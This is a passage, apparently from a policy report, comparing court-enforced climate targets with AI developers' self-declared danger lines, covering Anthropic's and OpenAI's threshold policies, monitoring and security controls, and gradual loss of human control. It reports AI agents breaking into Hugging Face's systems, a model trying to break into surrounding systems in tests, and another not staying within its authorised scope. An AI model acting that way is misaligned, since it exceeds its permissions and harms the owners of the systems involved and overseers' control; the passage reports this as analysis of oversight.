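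The District Court based the order on the duty of care in Dutch tort law. The higher courts relied instead on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply directly (International IDEA, *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*).

The government objected that Dutch emissions were a tiny share of the world's and that such decisions belonged to politicians. The Supreme Court answered that every country must do its part, since otherwise each could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It also said it was enforcing a minimum and leaving the choice of policies to the government. A harder objection is that the 25–40% range applied to developed countries as a group. It did not set a 25% minimum for each country, so the judges had to make that inference themselves.

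### What lowered Dutch emissions in 2020

Dutch emissions in 2020 were 25.5% below the 1990 level, so the government narrowly met the 25% target. The first estimate, in March 2021, was 24.5%, and the figure passed 25% only as the data improved, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda target* (2022). Mayer (2023), in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, calculates a 69% probability that the true cut was at least 25%, given the uncertainty in the data.

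The table combines his estimates with figures from Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022).

| | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Fall in emissions between 2019 and 2020 | 16 |
| Part of the fall from electricity, mainly because plants burned less coal | almost 9 |
| Part from transport, mainly because people stayed at home | 4.5 |
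| Part from heating buildings, because the year was warm | about 1.5 |
| Effect of the measures taken because of the court order | 1.3 |
| Margin by which the country met the target | 1.1 |

Commentators disagreed about how much the pandemic mattered. DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands reaches climate target, but luck played a major role* (2022) calls its effect limited and gives most of the credit to the fall in coal use. Coal did account for the largest part of the fall in emissions, but the country met the target by only 1.1 million tonnes. It would also have missed the target if people had travelled as much as in 2019, or probably if the weather had been colder. The official forecast, *Netherlands Climate and Energy Outlook 2020* (Abels-van Overveld, Blomjous and colleagues, 2020), projected that the government would succeed only if there was a large second wave of infections, the last months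 of the year were not too cold and Dutch power stations did not produce too much. Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, said the government had met the target mainly by coincidence, not "because of policy", according to NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*.

The government had promised to carry out the 2015 judgment while it appealed, but according to Mayer it took no measures until 2019. Its main step was to close the Hemweg coal plant at the end of 2019, five years earlier than planned. It also added money to a renewable energy subsidy and extended a waste tax to imported rubbish, but these two measures had almost no effect on emissions in 2020.

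Mayer's estimate depends almost entirely on how much the Hemweg coal plant would have emitted in 2020 if it had stayed open. It emitted about 2.4 million tonnes in 2019. Cheap gas was pushing coal out of the market in 2020, and emissions from Amercentrale, another coal plant of similar age, fell by 49%. Mayer assumes that Hemweg's would have fallen by the same percentage, so he estimates that the closure prevented 1.2 million tonnes of emissions. One plant is a weak basis for comparison, especially as Amercentrale was also switching to wood and other biomass. If Hemweg had run as it did in 2019, the closure would have prevented twice as much.

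Even if the measures saved only 1.3 million tonnes, which is Mayer's lower figure, the country would probably have narrowly missed the target without them, because it met the target by 1.1 million tonnes. Mayer doesn't draw this conclusion. The measures may have determined whether the government complied, although they contributed very little to the fall in emissions.

Mayer estimates that the court-driven measures together would lower Dutch emissions by 6.7 million tonnes between 2020 and 2029 but raise global emissions by 0.3 million. When Hemweg closed, the Netherlands imported more electricity, some of it from coal plants abroad, and the closure freed permits in the EU carbon market. He expects the waste tax to add 2.7 million tonnes to global emissions, because British waste that Dutch plants used to burn would go to landfill and give off methane. Without that tax, the other measures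 would lower global emissions by about 2.4 million tonnes.

Mayer concludes that short deadlines set by courts encourage hurried and counterproductive measures. But the government caused much of the hurry by waiting for four of the five years it had, and it chose to tax foreign waste without being told to by a judge. His estimate also leaves out any influence on wider policy. International IDEA says the case added to the pressure for the 2019 Climate Act, which aimed for a 49% cut by 2030, although that law was already in preparation. If the case led the government to cut emissions by even one extra percentage point of the 1990 level by 2030, the reduction would be 2.2 million tonnes a year, more than everything Mayer counted for 2020.

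The order did bind the government in a small way, since the government closed a working power station early and paid its owner €52.5 million in compensation. But it did not keep emissions down. The government accepted that the ceiling of 165.4 million tonnes also applied to later years, yet emissions rose to about 167.8 million tonnes in 2021, when gas prices and the economy recovered.

### Germany's rapid amendment

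Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly limits until then. Its longer-term goal was climate neutrality by 2050, but it contained few provisions for cutting emissions after 2030. A group of mostly young people, including the activist Luisa Neubauer, filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled largely in their favour in March 2021.

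The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. Parliament had written the Paris temperature goal into the Act, and the court treated this as parliament's own definition of that duty. The court then considered Germany's carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the country could emit consistent with a given temperature limit. Government advisers had put this at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, for a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C. The emissions that the Act allowed up to 2030 would use up nearly all of it. The court held that this threatened the freedom of people living after 2030, who would face drastic restrictions on anything that still produced carbon dioxide.

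The judges considered the budget too uncertain for them to rule the 55% target itself unlawful. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out a path for the years after 2030. Parliament amended the law less than three months after the ruling was published, and went further than it had to. It raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward to 2045.

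The ruling clearly affected the timing of the change but probably wasn't the only cause. The EU had just raised its own 2030 target, which would have forced Germany to tighten its targets anyway, and a federal election was due that September with the Greens doing well in the polls. Adopting higher targets for later years also required little immediate action. The demanding part of the Act was a rule that made each ministry propose emergency measures when its sector exceeded its yearly limit. Transport exceeded its limit repeatedly, and in 2024 parliament abolished that rule while keeping the 2030 and 2045 targets. The government now has to act only if forecasts show, two years running, that the economy as a whole will miss its target.

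### The Swiss refusal

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to Switzerland. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older women, brought the case, arguing that heatwaves threatened their health. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. Switzerland had missed its own target of cutting emissions by 20% by 2020, and it had not quantified its remaining emissions through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. Its voters had rejected a law with new targets in 2021, which left a gap in its climate legislation.

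The judges said a government must have a timetable for reaching neutrality, interim targets and evidence that it is on course. They did not choose a percentage, and they left the government wide discretion over policies.

Two months later both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the court had overstepped its role and that Switzerland was already doing enough. The government responded more mildly in August, arguing that climate laws adopted since the period the court examined met the court's requirements. A committee of European governments supervises compliance with the court's judgments. In March 2025 it declined to close the case and asked Switzerland for more information, but it has no practical way to force a rich democracy to adopt a carbon budget. The ruling may still matter more elsewhere, because courts in all 46 member states of the Council of Europe are expected to take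 account of it.

### Shell and the missing percentage

In 2022, Mayer counted only one case after Urgenda in which a court had imposed a figure on the defendant, and that defendant was a company. In May 2021, the court that had first decided Urgenda ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from the 2019 level by 2030. The order included scope 3 emissions, such as those from the fuel that Shell's customers burn. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, had argued that the duty of care applies to a large oil company as it does to a state.

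An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, but it found no scientific consensus on the percentage cut that a single oil and gas company must make. Global scenarios give averages, and a company can depart from an average for good reasons. For example, if Shell sells gas to a factory that used to burn coal, Shell's scope 3 emissions rise while global emissions fall. The judges also thought an order on scope 3 would achieve little, because Shell could comply by reselling less fuel and other traders would take over the business.

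The court saw no need to order cuts in emissions from Shell's own operations because Shell already planned to halve them by 2030 from the 2016 level. Shell had announced that plan in October 2021, five months after losing in the lower court. The lower court's judgment may therefore have led Shell to set the target that later helped it win its appeal. It is harder to say whether the judgment also changed Shell's emissions.

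Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court in February 2025 and has brought a second case to stop Shell from developing new oil and gas fields. The second case avoids the problem of setting a percentage, since a judge can prohibit a new field without calculating Shell's fair share of global cuts. Courts have become more willing to hear such claims. *Global Trends Summary* (Setzer, Higham and Chan, 2026) reports that since 2020 judges have decided whether 30 suits over companies' contributions to climate change could proceed, and let half go ahead. But *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) finds that none of these suits has yet led to an order to change behaviour or pay damages, apparently not counting the overturned order against Shell.

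### The world court on 1.5°C

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations at the request of the UN General Assembly. According to Just Security, the court held that 1.5°C has replaced 2°C as the primary temperature goal agreed by the parties to the Paris Agreement, and that governments have only limited discretion over what they pledge. Governments had often treated the content of their pledges as theirs alone to decide. The court based the 1.5°C finding on decisions at later summits, where the parties had resolved to aim for the lower temperature, so texts that many negotiators regarded as political now help to define a legal duty.

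According to CAUL OER Collective's *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, the court said that a country's climate pledge (its nationally determined contribution) must reflect its "highest possible ambition", meaning that it must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. All the pledges together must be capable of achieving that goal. Governments must then use their best efforts to carry out their pledges, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

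The standard in both cases is due diligence, which concerns a government's conduct rather than its results. A government that sets a serious target, passes suitable laws and still falls short because of a harsh winter has not necessarily broken the law, but one that chooses a target it could meet by doing nothing probably has. Türkiye's lax 2035 target would be hard to defend under this standard.

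The opinion does not specify how large each country's contribution should be, so a judge who wants to find a pledge inadequate still has to decide that country's share, the step that troubled the critics of Urgenda. The opinion is also not binding, though IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* says it carries considerable legal weight. A binding judgment would require one state to sue another, and the court can hear such a case only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States, China and Russia have not accepted it in general. The court said that human rights law and customary international law impose climate duties even on states outside the climate treaties, so the United States did not escape every obligation by leaving the Paris Agreement, but no court is in a position to enforce those duties against it.

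Lawyers began citing the opinion in national courts within months, according to Setzer and colleagues. In Malaysia, the environmental group RimbaWatch relies on it in a case about ministries' failure to regulate fossil fuel advertising. In January 2026 the District Court of The Hague found that the Netherlands had violated the rights of people on Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island, by failing to protect them adequately from climate change and to make its fair share of emissions cuts. On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the opinion. The latest round of pledges shows little sign of the opinion's influence.

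Litigants are also adapting to the likelihood that warming will pass 1.5°C. In a case filed in early 2026, three British groups argue that the UK can't do its fair share through domestic cuts alone and must also support reductions in other countries.

### Measured effects on companies

Investors seem to take some lawsuits seriously. *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* examined 108 climate lawsuits against companies listed in the United States and Europe between 2005 and 2021, and found that a new case or an unfavourable decision lowered a company's value by around 1%. Power Technology reports that the biggest fossil fuel and cement producers lost the most, 0.57% after a filing and 1.50% after an unfavourable judgment, and that the effect on other companies was not statistically significant. For a company worth $200 billion, a 1.5% loss is $3 billion, which is far more than a typical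 legal bill, but an oil company's shares can move as much on an ordinary day.

*Involuntary Disclosures through Climate Litigations* (Eliet-Doillet, 2024) found that climate lawsuits filed between 2012 and 2019 had no significant average effect on company value or emissions. Companies did cut their emissions significantly after cases that caught investors' attention. The lawsuits may have caused those cuts, but investors may also pay most attention to suits against companies already under pressure to change. Another analysis, of listed companies in the United States and Australia, found that American companies that had been sued cut their emissions substantially, especially after losing in court, while Australian ones showed no significant change. These findings make it plausible that some lawsuits lower a defendant's emissions, but they do not support a general estimate of how much.

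The quickest visible effects have come from a case that had little to do with targets. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled in Finch v. Surrey County Council that planners had to assess the emissions from burning a proposed well's oil before approving the well. Work at the site stopped, other fossil fuel projects had their licences suspended, and developers abandoned plans for a coal mine in Cumbria, according to Setzer and colleagues. A company can't drill without planning permission, so the ruling took effect without a minister having to design a new policy. How much it lowers global emissions depends on whether other producers supply the missing oil and coal.

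### Where courts can't reach

People have filed more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986, but 2,078 of these are in the United States and only 14% of the total are in the Global South. The number of cases is also a poor measure of what judges are willing to order. In 2020 a US appeals court dismissed Juliana v. United States, in which 21 young people sought a national plan to cut emissions, because it considered ordering one beyond its constitutional power. American judges can, however, review whether an agency has followed a particular law. They will have to do so for the government's February 2026 repeal of the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for much federal climate regulation.

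In China, the largest emitter, citizens cannot ask a court to strike down national climate policy. Russia left the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights in 2022, and no comparable international court has jurisdiction over Saudi Arabia. India is a partial exception, since its Supreme Court has recognised a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change. But litigation generally puts the most pressure on governments that already have strong courts and relatively ambitious targets. If their industries compete with those in countries where citizens cannot bring such cases, production and its emissions may move there, an effect known as carbon leakage.

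Even where courts can act, they are slow. More than seven years passed between Urgenda's letter and the final judgment, and the case against Shell has already taken up more than half of the period to 2030 that it was meant to influence. Politicians can also change the law once they expect to lose. New Zealand's government plans to shield companies from liability for climate damage, Bavaria has proposed a similar law for Germany, and a bill in the US Congress would stop existing climate suits against companies.

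These cases might also discourage the declarations they rely on. If a government's endorsement of 1.5°C can become evidence against it, its negotiators have a reason to resist such wording in the next summit text. Companies have a more immediate reason to say less, because claimants have won more than 65% of decided cases about misleading climate claims. New cases of this kind fell from 58 in 2023 to 31 in 2025. Setzer and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more careful about their claims, and that campaigners and regulators may be holding back for fear of driving companies to abandon their commitments.

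## What AI developers did at the danger lines they had declared

AI companies began publishing their own danger lines in 2023. These lines were voluntary, so judges had little basis for enforcing them the way Dutch judges enforced a 25% emissions cut. Two of the companies have since had to decide what to do when following a danger line could have slowed them down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew its promise to pause, which no model had yet triggered. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that a model had reached the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity. It began releasing that model two days later, after several weeks of extra precautions.

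### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stated safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two levels:

- At the High level, a model makes a known kind of severe harm much more likely. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
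- At the Critical level, a model could cause severe harm in a way that has no precedent. OpenAI promises safeguards during development too, because someone could steal or misuse the model, or the model could do damage on its own, before its release.

By severe harm OpenAI means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and decides in advance what score would suggest that it has. An internal committee weighs the score alongside other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The committee then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide, so a high score doesn't trigger anything by itself. A low score doesn't prove that the model is below the threshold, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

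Companies also measure the same danger differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for automated research at a model that could double the speed of AI progress, compressing two years at the 2018–2024 pace into one. One of OpenAI's Critical criteria is a model that produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Countries with Kyoto limits all counted tonnes by a common method, but there is no agreed method for measuring the speed of AI research, and each company does its own measuring.

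### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each would need to keep risk acceptable. The key commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its safety procedures. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did, but Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

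Anthropic had already moved some of its lines by then. In October 2024 it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. It also raised the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It said that these abilities did not need the stronger safeguards at the level it had first chosen, and that the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests.

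The part of the policy about safeguards had a visible result in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stronger protections against weapons misuse and theft for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had the protections ready, so it did not have to pause.

Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. No model had triggered the promise. Anthropic feared stopping while rivals with weaker protections carried on, and wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

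In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three that depend on its competitors. "Highly capable" here refers to the doubling of research speed.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
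| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards, so Anthropic doesn't promise any delay in that situation. It must still publish a report on the risks. If it relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it also needs approval from its board and from the trust that helps choose the board. Its promise to delay when it is ahead ends when it stops believing it has a significant lead, and it has to judge this without seeing its competitors' unreleased models.

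Anthropic's argument resembles the one about carbon leakage. It says that if a careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. But a company that stops also stops adding to the danger, so pausing alone makes the world less safe only if losing that company's safety research and influence outweighs the risk it would have added. Anthropic believes the loss could outweigh that risk. This may be right, but nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

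*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, Anthropic changed the policy openly and under its own rules. Canada similarly gave proper notice before it left the Kyoto Protocol, and both withdrew from their commitments before they had to make the sacrifices needed to keep them.

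The new policy also requires a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of them, launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report. Both are much less burdensome than suspending training. Version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

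### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by an outside critic, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified them in 2025. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

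Like Anthropic, OpenAI made an exception for what rivals do. It may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could lower its standard but would have to stay above 40%. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's because it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not drop them. OpenAI did not invoke it in any of its three announcements about GPT-6 Astra, the model that reached the threshold.

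In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents built on OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, after internal tests of Astra. OpenAI gave more detail about its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and announced its final decision in *Path to Astra* (2026).

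| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
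| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began the release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of the new controls and continued the rest. Whether that kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified its Critical standards. OpenAI could reply that the controls it introduced that day were those standards. It could also say that the duty began only with the formal finding on 1 September, by which time it considered the safeguards sufficient.

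OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before a model got this far, but on 18 August it was still planning to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

A developer that decides for itself when a model has crossed a danger line can put safeguards in place before announcing the crossing. This order may well be sensible for safety, but it means a promise to halt may never take effect.

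It is also hard to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done without a threshold. In August it gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's likely rating as reasons for slowing down. In September it linked the two-week pause to the incident. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another firm's systems, so it would probably have tightened its controls without any framework.

Some of the measures do seem to have resulted from the threshold. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, not only in training and evaluations as before. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and says the tighter security caused "great cost and delays". So the threshold probably constrained OpenAI to some extent, making development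 slower and more expensive for a few weeks without stopping it.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and decided what result was good enough. In its tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automated filters and account monitoring, have to catch the rest. In tests that offered a tempting opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time and Astra never did.

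OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. Shelving a planned release was arguably a bigger sacrifice than anything OpenAI did in August. But the reported problem was the model's behaviour, which a capability threshold doesn't measure.

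### Scoring promises to governments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies also signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It gave a company a point for each indicator that the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

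The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore averaged about 8 of 15 possible points. Expense may explain some of the low scores, since this was probably one of the more expensive promises to keep. But companies may also prefer not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and some of the 11 mostly don't build their own models.

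The scores measure disclosure, and the companies had promised to publish only some of this information, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, and the first companies didn't sign until July. Like the invented Country A, a company could get credit for something it had done before it signed. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, which would give at least some evidence of what they would have done without it.

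Wang and colleagues did not score the promise that comes closest to a danger line. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies, including Anthropic, promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's current policy fits badly with that promise. The policy allows the company to go ahead even when it considers the industry's overall risk high, if it can justify the decision partly by what other developers are doing.

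### Voluntary accords and enforceable laws

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it, though they may be embarrassed.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. An AI company could avoid these rules only by giving up its European customers.

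California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to check whether companies kept the White House commitments. Audits, which Illinois law now requires, could help with that weakness.

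The European and Californian rules largely let each company decide where its danger line is. They resemble the Paris Agreement in this respect, except that the company then has a legal duty to follow the framework it wrote. Because it can be fined for breaking that framework, it has a reason to promise less in it.

Companies already seem to keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also wrote a separate document for the Californian law. The blogger thezvi argues that this showed Anthropic would submit one text for the law and keep another "for real" (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A more charitable explanation is that the two documents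 have different purposes and legal definitions. But as long as they are separate, a company can break its more ambitious promises without breaking the law.

### What company leaders say they would do together

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, provided that several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same terms. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and no single lab should decide the pace. Both positions let a company continue developing AI at full speed until others act.

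Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident suggested that more capable agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

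1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

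Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would not by itself slow development. The steps that would slow it depend on other companies and governments.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

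Altman's reply matched a rival's promise within days, which is what Amodei hopes for when he talks about a "race to the top". But the companies seem to have done less than they promised, even though the step was far less demanding than a pause. In December thezvi wrote that they were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on all AI companies than Anthropic is trying out on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a law to limit its speed. Under his proposal, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is meanwhile trying out a 14-day wait, with an exemption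 for safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic therefore says it would accept a wait four to six times as long if the law imposed it on everyone. This fits the view of Downs and his co-authors that competitors will make deep commitments only if something holds the others to them. But no such law exists, and asking for one requires little of the company. A critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to the plan, objects that such rules would protect established companies that can afford enough lawyers. A few hours after Amodei published his proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

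### A delay that no threshold required

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic postponed it to improve the model's alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend) and the protection of its weights. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continue.

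Anthropic delayed a major training run nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Nothing in its published account suggests that a capability threshold required the delay. This is some evidence that a developer can take costly precautions without a declared line, so when a company that has such a line takes precautions, it is harder to credit the line for them.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports.

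Sceptics point out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. The blog accepts that there probably was a delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it adds that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not hold up the products it had to sell that quarter. However, Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

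Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, a judgment that Anthropic alone will make.

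## Whether a declared line on loss of human control would bind rival developers

The danger lines that Anthropic and OpenAI declared mostly concern abilities that could cause an identifiable disaster, such as a large cyberattack. People could also lose control of AI gradually, without any such disaster. A line meant to prevent that would have to stop developers while their products were working well and customers wanted more of them.

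### Losing control without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever its leaders would prefer. If AI does the work instead, that pressure weakens, and votes and strikes lose much of their force. Human control could then erode without anyone planning it.

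For over a century, American workers have received about 60% of national income as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaces most workers, people will receive less of the money and companies will have less reason to cater to them, even if total output keeps growing. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment would lose business to a faster rival that didn't.

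Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can already write, recommend and discuss ideas, and some people treat them as friends or therapists. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could survive no matter how much it harmed people.

States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police. Governments know that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which can ignore their citizens more than states funded by taxes can. A government funded by AI companies' profits, with automated police, could keep holding elections but have little need to listen to voters.

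Attempts to repair one of these systems can weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that doesn't depend on them. In a mild version, people stay rich but lose influence. In the worst version, they can't afford land, energy or food, and may die out.

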